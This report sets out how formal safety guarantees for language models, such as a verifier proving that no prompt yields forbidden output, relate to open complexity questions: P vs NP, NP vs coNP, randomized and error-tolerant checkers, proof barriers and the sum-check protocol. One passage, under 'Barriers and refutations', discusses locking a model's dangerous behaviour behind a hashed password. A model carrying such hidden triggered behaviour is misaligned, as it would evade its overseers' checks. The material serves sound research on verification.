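# When proving an alignment method works would require resolving open complexity questions

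## Complexity classes, circuits and formal guarantees

Computational complexity theory is the mathematical study of how much time, memory or randomness a computer needs to solve a problem. Its best-known question, whether P equals NP, has been open since the early 1970s. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Complexity theory becomes relevant to this research when someone wants a guarantee, which is a mathematical statement that a method gives safe or correct results under stated conditions. For some methods, proving the guarantee would also settle P versus NP or another open question in complexity theory.

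Suppose a developer has a language model and a fast program that recognises forbidden outputs, such as usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer wants proof that no prompt will produce such an output. Testing cannot provide this proof because there are too many possible prompts. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), at 16 bits per token, is a string of 16,000 bits, and the number of such strings has more than 4,800 digits. So the developer plans a verifier, a program that takes the full description of any model and returns "safe" if no prompt triggers a forbidden output and "unsafe" otherwise. The verifier has to finish in reasonable time even on large models. Since people will rely on it, the developer also wants a theorem that it is always right and always fast.

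That theorem would prove P = NP, while a proof that no such verifier can exist would prove P ≠ NP.

### Fast to solve, fast to check

A decision problem is an infinite set of yes-or-no questions of one kind, such as "is this number prime?", and each question is an instance. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed k, it stops within about n^k steps on every instance of n bits. P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms solve. "Does this model produce a forbidden output on this one prompt?" is in P, because running the model and checking its output answers the question. Theorists draw the line at polynomials partly for convenience. *P ?= NP*, Aaronson's 2017 survey of the P versus NP problem, explains that under this definition a fast program that calls fast subroutines still counts as fast, and the class does not depend on the make of computer.

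NP is the class of decision problems in which every yes-answer has a certificate, a short string, specific to one instance, that lets a fast checker confirm the answer. Formally, a problem L is in NP if there are a polynomial-time checker M and a polynomial p such that, for every instance x of length |x|,

x ∈ L ⇔ there is a string w of p(|x|) bits for which M(x, w) accepts.

Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether Facebook contains 300 users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names is a certificate, and the checker only has to look up 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus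 NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

Swapping yes and no in the definition of NP gives coNP, the class in which every no-answer has a certificate. "Is this model safe on every prompt?" is a coNP question. One bad prompt proves that the answer is no, but it's much less obvious what short string could prove that the answer is yes.

### A trained network as a circuit

In complexity theory, a circuit is a fixed, loop-free arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a function of n bits. Its size is the number of gates.

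A trained neural network with fixed precision can also be written as a circuit. Each weight and intermediate value takes up a fixed number of bits, such as 16, and adding or multiplying two such numbers takes at most a few thousand gates. Any function from 16 bits to 16 bits, including the network's nonlinear function, is a table of 65,536 entries, which gates can encode. With a maximum prompt length, the network performs a fixed list of these operations, and wiring them together gives one very large circuit. A reply of up to T tokens requires a chain of T copies, each of which takes the earlier tokens as input. If the model picks its tokens at random, the random bits become extra inputs. The program that recognises forbidden outputs is then converted to gates and attached. Aaronson calls the general construction "more like electrical engineering than mathematics" and describes how it turns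 any machine running for t steps into a circuit of size polynomial in t.

The result is a single circuit C, with C(x) = 1 exactly when input x triggers a forbidden output. The claim that no input triggers bad behaviour then means that C(x) = 0 for every x in {0,1}^n.

Circuits can also be translated into neural networks, and the developer's predicament depends on this. A common type of artificial neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. On inputs that are 0 or 1, max(0, a + b − 1) is AND and max(0, 1 − a) is NOT, and those two gates are enough to build any circuit. So a verifier that works on every network can also be used to verify any circuit.

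### Reductions and completeness

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A looser kind lets the algorithm for A call a solver for B many times. With either kind, any fast algorithm for B yields one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

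The relevant NP-complete problem is circuit satisfiability, which is deciding whether some input makes a given circuit output 1. Every NP problem reduces to it because, given the problem's checker M and an instance x, we can build a circuit that runs M(x, w) with x wired in and w left as the input. That circuit outputs 1 for some w exactly when x has a certificate.

The verifier answers "unsafe" exactly when some input makes C output 1, so it solves circuit satisfiability. If it runs in polynomial time, then P = NP. A standard technique would also let the developer use it to find a bad prompt for an unsafe model. The developer fixes the first bit of the prompt to 0 and runs the verifier on the restricted model. If the answer is still "unsafe", the bit stays 0; otherwise it must be 1. Repeating this for each remaining bit gives a complete bad prompt after n runs. Conversely, if P = NP then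 a polynomial-time verifier exists, so proving that none exists would prove P ≠ NP.

Suppose the developer asks only that every safe model have a short certificate of its safety, however long it takes to find. A theorem that such certificates always exist would prove NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-complete. Aaronson points out that NP could equal coNP even if P and NP differ. Every safe model would then have a short proof of safety, but finding it might be infeasible.

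### Randomness, advice, memory and very long certificates

BPP is the class of problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve using random bits, answering each instance correctly with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the algorithm and taking a majority vote can make the error probability arbitrarily small. An example is polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from additions and multiplications over a finite field (a finite number system with the usual arithmetic) computes the zero polynomial. The test evaluates the formula at a random value of its variable and answers yes if the result is zero. A nonzero polynomial of degree d is zero at no more than d points, so with degree 100 and a field of about a million elements, the chance of error is at most about 1 in 10,000.

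P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits solve, with a separate circuit for each input length n. An equivalent definition uses advice, a string that the algorithm receives along with its input and that depends only on the input's length. The advice need not be computable, so P/poly contains some undecidable problems. One is to decide, given a string of n zeros, whether the nth program in a fixed numbering of all computer programs ever halts. No algorithm can answer this for every n, but one bit of advice per length is enough. Some alignment papers use "advice string" for what complexity theorists call a certificate. A certificate applies to one instance and the checker need not assume it is correct, whereas advice applies to every instance of a given length and the algorithm relies on it without checking it.

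A circuit lower bound is a proof that some function needs circuits larger than a stated size. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that proving P ≠ NP would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a problem like his Facebook example, and then ruling out all other efficient algorithms. If the weights may change freely with the input size, showing that they all fail proves the stronger statement that NP is not contained in P/poly.

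PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. A typical example is deciding who wins from a given position in Go, on an n × n board with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. A win has no obvious short certificate, since a certificate would have to list a reply to every line of play.

NEXP is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and the checker may take exponential time. One problem in NEXP is deciding, given some types of square tile with coloured edges and a number N in ordinary digits, whether copies of the tiles can cover an N × N floor so that touching edges match. The certificate is a plan of the whole floor, so if N has 30 digits, it fits on one line but the certificate has at least 10^58 entries.

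Theorists have proved that P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXP, and that coNP and BPP also lie between P and PSPACE. P is known to be smaller than NEXP, so at least one inclusion in the chain is strict, but no one has proved which. Leonard Adleman proved that BPP lies inside P/poly. Repeating a randomized algorithm enough times brings its chance of error on any one input below 2^(−2n). There are only 2^n inputs of length n, so the chance that a random string of bits makes the algorithm fail on even one of them is below 2^(−n). Some string therefore works for all of them and can serve as the advice.

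The questions below were still open in early December 2026.

| Question | Answer most theorists expect | What that answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| P = NP? | No | Some problems are easy to check and hard to solve |
| NP = coNP? | No | Some safe circuits have no short certificate of safety |
| P = BPP? | Yes | Randomness never gives more than a polynomial speed-up |
| P = PSPACE? | No | Polynomial memory can do more than polynomial time |
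| NP ⊆ P/poly? | No | Even a custom-built circuit for each input length doesn't help |
| NEXP ⊆ P/poly? | No | Some NEXP problem needs circuits of more than polynomial size |

In a 2012 poll by Gasarch that Aaronson cites, 126 respondents said P ≠ NP and 9 said P = NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%. He had put it at 97% until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about the same problems that Gasarch had called widely believed. Expert expectation is decent evidence in this field, but it proved wrong about that hypothesis this autumn.

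### Arithmetic circuits

Arithmetic circuits have gates that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. The standard test case compares two functions of an n × n matrix, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant adds up n! products of entries, half with a minus sign. The permanent adds up the same products without the minus signs. For the matrix with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works out a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. VP is the class of polynomial families that have polynomial degree and polynomially many variables and that polynomial-size arithmetic circuits can compute. The determinant is in VP. VNP consists of sums of VP polynomials over all 0–1 settings of some extra variables, and the permanent is VNP-complete over any field in which 1 + 1 ≠ 0. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, so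 no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits compute the permanent. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, the result doesn't carry over to the classes in the table because circuits that work on individual bits may be much more powerful.

### What a guarantee covers

A worst-case guarantee covers every instance, and an average-case guarantee covers most instances from a stated distribution. For AI systems, this choice applies separately to prompts and to models.

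The developer could replace the claim "no prompt triggers a forbidden output" with "fewer than one in a million prompts from ordinary traffic do". Testing about three million prompts sampled independently from that traffic, without a failure, would support the weaker claim with 95% confidence. The weaker claim gives little assurance against an attacker, who doesn't pick prompts from ordinary traffic.

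A developer could ask the verifier to work on every network, or only on most of the networks that a particular training procedure produces. NP-completeness applies only to the first requirement. According to Aaronson, it is a longstanding open problem whether P ≠ NP even implies that some NP problem is hard on average. Random instances are often easy. A random logical formula with few clauses per variable is almost always satisfiable, and the hard cases cluster around one ratio, about 4.27 clauses per variable when each clause has three variables. The trained networks that people care about could therefore turn out to be far easier to verify than arbitrary ones, though the theory so far doesn't guarantee this.

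Guarantees also differ in whether they are asymptotic, holding for all sufficiently large sizes, or concrete: this model, prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, this many steps. Every class defined above is asymptotic. At a single size a finite table of answers solves any problem, so a proof that one particular model is safe needn't touch P versus NP at all. The developer could simply attach a filter that replaces every forbidden output with a refusal. The proof of safety then takes one line. (That exit is open only because the example assumed a fast program that recognises forbidden outputs, which is a lot to assume.)

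An asymptotic result can make a problem look easier or harder than it is at concrete sizes. Aaronson compares a running time of 1.0000001^n, which is exponential, with n^1000, which is polynomial. At n = 1,000,000, the first is about 1.1 steps and the second is 10^6000. Such cases do occur, but they are rare among the problems people study, where polynomial usually means linear, quadratic or cubic. Fortnow notes on the Computational Complexity blog that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to ever use, and he expects that the algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis will never beat the solvers already in use.

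## How a guarantee can depend on an open question

Let G be a guarantee about an AI system and Q a statement that nobody has proved or disproved. "G depends on Q" can mean several things, with different implications for whether G is true.

If a guarantee G implies Q, an answer to an open question, then G can't be more probable than Q. So anyone who thinks Q is false, as most theorists think P = NP is, should doubt G at least as much as Q. If experts think Q is true, the implication gives no reason to doubt G, but a proof of G would also prove Q, so it is likely to be hard to find. The implication also gives little support to G, because Q can be true while G is false.

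The doubt that G inherits from Q is only as reliable as the experts' judgement of Q, and experts can be confident and wrong. One example is the matrix multiplication exponent ω, the smallest number such that computers can multiply two n × n matrices in about n^ω steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express extreme confidence that ω = 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that ω = 9/4.

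If an unproven statement Q implies a guarantee G, then G is conditional on Q and at least as probable as Q. For example, NP = coNP would imply the no-coincidence conjecture in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which concerns short explanations of surprising circuit behaviour. If someone disproves Q, G loses that support but may still be true. Fortnow makes this point about the Exponential Time Hypothesis in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Among other things, the hypothesis implied that no algorithm for finding k mutual friends in a network does essentially better than trying every group of k. That conclusion lost its support in October, but nobody has shown it to be false.

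Sometimes the failure of a guarantee G would imply an open conjecture Q. Disproving G is then at least as hard as proving Q, so G may go unrefuted for decades only because refuting it would settle a famous problem. The lack of a refutation is therefore weak evidence that G is true.

A barrier is a theorem that some family of proof techniques cannot prove G. By itself, it does not change the probability that G is true.

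The examples below concern a circuit C that outputs 1 on a bad input. C is safe if it has no bad input.

| Relation | Guarantee G | Open statement Q, or technique |
|---|---|---|
| G implies Q, and most experts believe Q | Some fast program without randomness estimates any circuit's share of bad inputs to within one percentage point | P = BPP |
| G implies Q, and most experts doubt Q | Some fast checker is always right about whether a circuit is safe | P = NP |
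| Q implies G | The Alignment Research Center's no-coincidence conjecture | NP = coNP |
| The failure of G implies Q | Every safe circuit has a short certificate of safety | P ≠ NP |
| A known technique cannot prove G | If P ≠ NP, a developer can lock dangerous behaviour behind a password that no fast attacker finds | Non-adaptive reductions, explained below |

### Exact checkers and P = NP

A checker is exact if it correctly determines, for every circuit C, whether C has a bad input. A polynomial-time exact checker exists if and only if P = NP.

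The verifier example outlined the proof that a fast exact checker exists if and only if P = NP. Let L be any problem in NP, and let M be the program that checks its certificates. For each instance x, let C_x be the circuit that takes w as input and runs M(x, w). C_x has a bad input exactly when x is a yes-instance, so a fast exact checker would solve L, and P = NP would follow. In the other direction, "does C have a bad input?" is an NP problem, because a bad input is a certificate for a yes answer. If P = NP, some polynomial-time program solves this problem, and that program is a fast exact checker.

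The theorem concerns whether any fast, exact checker exists, but a developer usually has a particular program in mind. Proving that this program is exact and fast would prove P = NP. Disproving that claim may require only one circuit on which the program gives the wrong answer, and finding one would not resolve whether P = NP.

A proof of P = NP might also not give the developer a usable checker, because it could show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying one. Aaronson describes a partial remedy called Levin's universal search, which runs all possible programs in parallel and stops when one of them prints a valid solution. If P = NP, this procedure finds a bad input for every unsafe circuit in polynomial time, though the polynomial is far too large for practical use. On a safe circuit it runs forever, unless the developer knows the polynomial and so can tell when to stop the search.

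If the developer gave up polynomial time and asked only for something faster than trying every input, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not obviously help. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of whether some setting of n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. The exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n. But the standard translation of C into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate, and a language model with 16,000 input bits can have trillions of gates, so trying every input would still be quicker. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's version of the algorithm is itself exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

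### Certificates and NP = coNP

Suppose instead that the checker receives a certificate π along with the circuit C. If C is safe, the checker accepts at least one π of length polynomial in the size of C, and if C is unsafe, it rejects every π. A polynomial-time checker of this kind exists if and only if NP = coNP.

Suppose there is such a checker V, and take any problem L in coNP. No-instances of L have certificates, so there is a fast program M such that x is a no-instance exactly when M(x, w) accepts for some w. Build C_x as before. Then x is a yes-instance exactly when C_x is safe, so a certificate that C_x is safe also certifies that x is a yes-instance. L is therefore in NP, so coNP ⊆ NP, and swapping yes and no gives NP ⊆ coNP.

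Conversely, if NP = coNP, then the coNP problem of deciding whether C is safe is also in NP. By the definition of NP, every safe C then has a certificate of polynomial length that a checker can verify in polynomial time.

If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because swapping the yes and no answers of a fast program gives a fast program for the opposite problem. Proving that, whichever checker is used, some safe circuits lack short certificates would therefore prove P ≠ NP, so nobody is likely to refute the certificate guarantee soon, even though most theorists think it's false.

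Part of the reason for believing that NP ≠ coNP is that equality would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes that generalises NP and coNP. Questions at its second level combine the "there is" of NP with the "for all" of coNP. One such question is whether there is a filter of at most 10,000 gates that lets a given list of harmless prompts through and makes the model safe on all prompts. If NP = coNP, "safe on all prompts" can be replaced by "there is a short certificate of safety", so asking whether a suitable filter and certificate exist is a single NP question. The same step removes every higher level, so the whole hierarchy collapses to NP. Aaronson reports that many computer scientists believe the hierarchy does not collapse at any level.

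### Randomized checkers

If the checker can use random bits, with the error rate that BPP allows, the construction of C_x puts every NP problem in BPP. If P = BPP, then P = NP follows. Without that assumption, we know only that the whole polynomial hierarchy would lie inside BPP, because randomized checks could replace the "there is" and "for all" steps one by one.

BPP in turn lies inside the second level, by a theorem of Lautemann that Fortnow sets out in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). First repeat the randomized algorithm until its error probability is below 2^(−n). Write A(x, r) for "the algorithm accepts x with random bits r", where r has m bits, and u ⊕ v for the string with a 1 wherever u and v differ. The correct answer is yes exactly when

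∃ z₁, …, z_m ∀ y: A(x, z₁ ⊕ y) or … or A(x, z_m ⊕ y).

The set of random strings that lead to acceptance can cover every string y with m shifted copies if it contains nearly all random strings, but not if it contains almost none. So a fast randomized checker would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level, which most theorists also think does not happen.

The developer could at least ensure that the checker never labels a safe circuit "unsafe". After an initial "unsafe" verdict, the checker uses the bit-by-bit search from the verifier example to look for a bad input, then runs C on it to confirm. If the search finds no bad input, the checker outputs "safe". Every final "unsafe" verdict therefore comes with proof. The checker can still label an unsafe circuit "safe", which is the worse kind of error, but repeating the check makes this as rare as the developer likes.

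A checker that uses both random bits and certificates runs into the same problem. Aaronson cites Boppana, Håstad and Zachos, who proved that such a checker would also collapse the polynomial hierarchy to the second level. Under a plausible assumption about pseudorandom generators, it would imply that NP = coNP.

### Checkers that answer "don't know" or make mistakes

If a checker may answer "don't know" on any input, its existence implies nothing about open complexity questions, because a program that always gives that answer qualifies. Its existence does have implications once the developer limits how often it may answer "don't know".

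Suppose the checker fails on at most q(m) of the circuits whose descriptions are m bits long, where q is a polynomial and a failure is either a "don't know" or a wrong answer. With m = 10,000 and q(m) = m³, that is at most a trillion failures among roughly 10^3010 strings. We can make this checker exact by adding dummy gates to a given circuit C, which don't affect its output, to produce 2q(m) + 1 different versions whose descriptions all have the same length m. We then run the checker on every version and take the majority answer. At most q(m) of the runs can fail, so the majority is right, and P = NP.

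Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, credit the general result, which covers every NP-hard problem, to Ogiwara and Watanabe. They also describe results that allow more failures. If there are at most n^((log n)^c) failures at length n, for some constant c, then every NP problem has an algorithm whose running time has the same form. Buhrman and Hitchcock proved that the polynomial hierarchy still collapses if the number of failures eventually stays below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0.

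These counts depend on how people write circuits down, though. Adding enough ones after each circuit can turn a description of length s into one of length about s^k, for a chosen number k. Almost every string of a given length is then not a properly written circuit, and the checker can dismiss it. Even if the checker answers "don't know" on every real circuit, it fails on only about 2^(n^(1/k)) strings of length n. *Roughly Polynomial Time* (2016) re-encodes NP-complete problems to get exponentially low failure rates from algorithms that never give a wrong answer. A developer therefore can't judge a checker by its low failure rate without knowing which circuits people will actually submit to it.

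It's therefore more useful to state the failure rate for a distribution of circuits, and what the guarantee implies then depends on which distributions it covers. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) explains that a low failure rate under every distribution is no easier to achieve than an exact checker, because one specially constructed distribution is as hard as the worst case. A guarantee that covers only the distributions a fast program can sample from would still rule out one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs, and therefore most cryptography. Whether it would also imply P = NP is open. A low failure rate under one named distribution may have no such consequences.

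A target that allows a few wrong answers is also easier for a bad checker to meet than one that allows only a few "don't know" answers. If 99.9% of submitted circuits are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" is wrong only 0.1% of the time, without looking at any of them. A checker that must never be wrong has to recognise the cases it can't handle and answer "don't know", and *Roughly Polynomial Time* warns that recognising them may itself be hard.

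### Restricted families of circuits

A developer may need to check only circuits of a particular form. An efficient exact checker for those circuits would still imply P = NP if every NP problem reduces to them, which can depend on seemingly small details of the form. For example, if C is an AND of ORs, each over at most three inputs or their negations, an efficient exact checker exists if and only if P = NP. If each OR has at most two, a linear-time algorithm can check C. Checking is also easy if C is an AND of parity equations, such as "an odd number of inputs 2, 7 and 9 are 1".

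Shallowness alone doesn't help, since an AND of ORs has only two layers. Regular structure doesn't necessarily help either. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that solvers routinely handle huge formulas from industry, including some used to validate parts of Intel's Core i7 processor, but need exponential time on random formulas. They suggest that industrial formulas are easier because much smaller circuits can generate them. But a method that solved all extremely compressible formulas in slightly more than polynomial time would prove EXP = NEXP. This is the exponential-time counterpart of P = NP, and it is also an open question.

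Trained networks are a restricted family too. Extending the hardness proof to them would require a reduction whose outputs are networks that training could produce. The circuit C_x doesn't qualify, because the reduction builds it gate by gate.

### Barriers and refutations

Suppose a developer locks a model's dangerous behaviour behind a password, so that C outputs 1 only on inputs that contain the password. An attacker who has the weights could read a stored password, so the model instead stores f(password), where f is a one-way function, and compares it with f of whatever the user types. The developer would like to prove that if P ≠ NP, a suitable f exists and no fast attacker succeeds with more than a tiny probability.

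The natural way to prove this is a reduction showing that anyone who could usually break such locks could also solve every NP problem. The reduction would turn a hard instance into a set of locks, give them to the attacker, and compute the solution from the replies. It is non-adaptive if it chooses all the locks before seeing any reply. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that, under standard assumptions, no non-adaptive reduction that treats the attacker as a black box can do this. Their theorem doesn't rule out reductions that choose later locks based on earlier replies, or ones that inspect the attacker's code. The locks may also be secure even if no such proof exists, and everyday cryptography relies on one-way functions.

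Theorists have also proved statements to which a barrier applies. One is that BQP, the class of problems that quantum computers solve in polynomial time, lies inside IP, the class of problems for which an untrusted prover can convince a fast randomized checker by answering its questions. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle, a black box that answers questions of one kind in a single step, such that BQP no longer lies inside IP when both classes have access to it. A proof technique that works equally well with every oracle therefore cannot prove that BQP lies inside IP, and the existing proof uses a different technique.

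There are three barriers to proving P ≠ NP, and Aaronson's survey notes that mathematicians have overcome each of them in other results. Aaronson thinks the barriers reveal weaknesses in certain techniques rather than in the foundations of mathematics. The recent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, for example, end with a diagonalization, an argument that constructs something to differ from every candidate in turn. Aaronson thinks this should let them evade the natural proofs barrier.

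The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, and VP ≠ VNP, which dates from the late 1970s, both remained open until autumn 2026. The hypothesis was then refuted, meaning proved false, and VP ≠ VNP was proved true. The decades of difficulty had not indicated whether either statement was true.

A statement can therefore be hard to prove and still likely to be true, and experts routinely believe statements they think are hard to prove. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes of believing that P ≠ NP but not expecting to live to see a proof, by human or machine. The Alignment Research Center leans towards believing its no-coincidence conjecture, but thinks that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it. Estimates of difficulty can also be wrong. Aaronson, for example, had not expected any proof that ω > 2 to be much easier than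 a proof of P ≠ NP.

Failed attempts are sometimes evidence, depending on what people were attempting. To prove that no fast exact checker exists, someone has to rule out every possible program, so Aaronson finds the lack of such a proof not very surprising, even if P ≠ NP. But if a fast exact checker did exist, people might have found it without being able to prove that it works. This is roughly what happened with linear programming and primality testing, where methods that were fast in practice came decades before a full theory of why. For NP-complete problems, the software industry has found no promising lead in more than fifty years of work.

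## Relativization and algebrization: what oracle arguments rule out

The oldest barrier to settling P versus NP comes from asking what would change if every program had access to the same oracle. An oracle is a set A of bit strings. A program with oracle A can write down any string and learn in one step whether it belongs to A. P^A and NP^A are the classes P and NP when programs and certificate checkers may consult A.

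Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, proved that

- for some oracle A, P^A = NP^A;
- for some oracle B, P^B ≠ NP^B.

A proof relativizes if it stays valid when every machine involved gets the same oracle. There is an oracle A for which P^A = NP^A, so no relativizing proof can show that P ≠ NP. There is also an oracle B for which P^B ≠ NP^B, so no relativizing proof can show that P = NP.

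### An oracle that makes P and NP equal

The oracle A has to be so powerful that certificates add nothing to it. Any PSPACE-complete problem will do, such as deciding who wins from a position in Go when the number of moves has a reasonable limit. The proof is a chain of inclusions that ends where it began:

NP^A ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ P^A ⊆ NP^A.

The first inclusion holds because a program for any problem in NP^A can try the certificates one at a time, reusing the same polynomial amount of memory. Whenever the checker would query the oracle, the program computes the winner of the Go position itself, which also takes only polynomial memory. The second holds because every PSPACE problem reduces to Go, so a fast program can translate its instance into a position and query the oracle for the winner. The third holds because a checker can ignore its certificate. All the classes in the chain are therefore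 equal.

### An oracle that separates them

The oracle B contains strings that a fast search can't find but a certificate can identify. The problem is to decide, given n zeros, whether B contains any string of length n. This problem is in NP^B for every B, because any string of length n in B is a certificate that can be checked with one oracle query.

Baker and colleagues build B so that no polynomial-time program with access to B solves this problem. They list all such programs as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each with a clock that stops it after p_i(n) steps. At stage i of the construction, they ensure that P_i fails to solve the problem.

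1. Choose a length n greater than that of any string an earlier stage touched, and large enough that p_i(n) < 2^n.
2. Run P_i on n zeros. Answer its questions from what B contains so far, which means "no" for every string of length n.
3. If P_i accepts, keep every string of length n out of B for good. If P_i rejects, add to B one string of length n that P_i did not ask about.

Either way, P_i gives the wrong answer on n zeros. Later stages only add strings too long for P_i to have queried, so its answer stays wrong.

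Step 3 works because the program always leaves at least one string unqueried. At n = 10, a program that makes at most n² queries can check no more than 100 of the 1,024 strings of that length, which leaves at least 924 to choose from. A program that makes n^10 queries could check all 1,024, so its stage would use a length of at least 59, where 2^n overtakes n^10.

This is a diagonalization, and small changes to it give other oracles. Baker and colleagues build one relative to which NP ≠ coNP by asking for a certificate that the oracle has no string of length n. If some certificate makes the checker accept, the checker queried only polynomially many strings on that run, so they add one it did not query. The checker still accepts the claim, which is now false. They also construct an oracle relative to which P ≠ NP but NP = coNP. Relativizing techniques therefore can't settle whether every safe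 circuit has a short certificate of safety, even given a proof that P ≠ NP.

Oracles like B are more common than oracles like A, at least in a topological sense due to Kurt Mehlhorn, under which the computable oracles that make P and NP equal form a negligible set. This isn't evidence that P ≠ NP, because real computers have no oracle.

### What relativizes

Most diagonalization arguments relativize. They typically need only that we can write programs as strings and that one program can run another without much slowdown. Both remain true with an oracle, because the simulating program can pass the simulated program's queries to the oracle. The lecture notes *Relativizations. Baker-Gill-Solovay Theorem* (Lee, Liu and Okpara, 2003) give the example of the space hierarchy theorem, which states that programs with substantially more memory can solve more problems, and which holds relative to every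 oracle.

Several arguments from earlier in this report also relativize. Adleman's proof that BPP ⊆ P/poly counts random strings and doesn't depend on how the algorithm works. Lautemann's covering argument and the bit-by-bit search for a bad prompt relativize for similar reasons. The proof that a fast exact checker exists if and only if P = NP does too, as long as the circuits may contain gates that query the oracle.

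Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that ordinary diagonalization would separate P from NP, or that anyone would find a general method for quickly simulating certificate checkers without certificates. They suggested that studying specific, natural problems was more likely to lead to a proof of P ≠ NP. Their view goes slightly beyond what their theorem establishes, because a proof of P ≠ NP may consist almost entirely of relativizing steps, including diagonalization, as long as at least one step fails for some oracle.

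A theorem about a specific family of techniques is worth more than a long record of failure. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch asks whether we could safely conclude that known techniques can't solve a problem if AI had failed on it for ten years. He thinks probably not, because AI may never make every connection between parts of mathematics, and companies may stop trying. The two oracles do support a firm conclusion, but it covers a narrower family than "known techniques". Fortnow judged on Computational Complexity that none of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 brought P versus NP any closer to resolution.

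### Arithmetization and the sum-check protocol

In the early 1990s theorists found a technique that doesn't relativize, called arithmetization, which replaces the gates of a formula with arithmetic. a AND b becomes ab, NOT a becomes 1 − a, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab. The resulting polynomial agrees with the formula whenever the inputs are 0 or 1, but we can also evaluate it at inputs such as 5 and 7, where the formula is undefined.

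Suppose a formula outputs 1 on bad inputs and 0 on all others, and a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a fast checker that there are no bad inputs. If a polynomial agrees with the formula on all 0–1 inputs, its sum over those inputs is the number of bad ones, so the prover has to show that this sum is zero. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a way to do this, now usually called the sum-check protocol.

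Take the formula "(x OR y) AND NOT x AND NOT y", which no input satisfies. Its polynomial is

p(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y).

All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101. The prime must exceed the number of possible inputs, or a positive count of bad inputs could wrap around to zero. The conversation then goes as follows.

1. The prover sends a polynomial in x alone, g₁(x) = p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) = x − x². The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0.
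2. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and computes g₁(5) = −20. The prover now has to show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends g₂(y) = p(5, y) = −20 + 36y − 16y². The checker confirms that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −20 + 0 = −20.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 7, and computes g₂(7) = −552. It then computes p(5, 7) from the formula, without the prover's help. The result is (−23)(−4)(−6) = −552, so the checker accepts.

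The formula "x AND NOT y" has one bad input, x = 1 and y = 0, so a prover who claims it has none is lying. Its polynomial is x(1 − y). The honest first message is g₁(x) = x, but then g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 and the checker rejects. The prover therefore has to send a false polynomial, such as 1 − 2x, which passes the first test. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree at no more than one point, and x and 1 − 2x agree only at 34 (modulo 101). Unless the checker happens to pick 34, the prover has to lie again to defend a second false claim. After the last round the checker computes the true value itself. A cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 2/101.

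In general, with n variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime q, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/q. Choosing a large enough prime makes this probability as small as desired. The protocol takes n rounds, while direct checking would take 2^n evaluations.

Applying these rules layer by layer to a deep circuit could produce a polynomial of enormous degree. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008), in *Algebrization*, use a standard remedy, which is to give each gate its own variable. For an AND gate g with inputs i and j, the polynomial gets the factor

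x_g x_i x_j + (1 − x_g)(1 − x_i x_j),

which is 1 if x_g has the correct value and 0 otherwise. Only correct settings of the gates then contribute to the sum. So a prover could convince a fast checker that a neural network is safe on every prompt, although there would be a round for every gate, and the prover would have to compute sums with exponentially many terms. Since deciding whether a circuit is safe is coNP-complete, this puts all of coNP inside IP, the class of problems for which such conversations exist.

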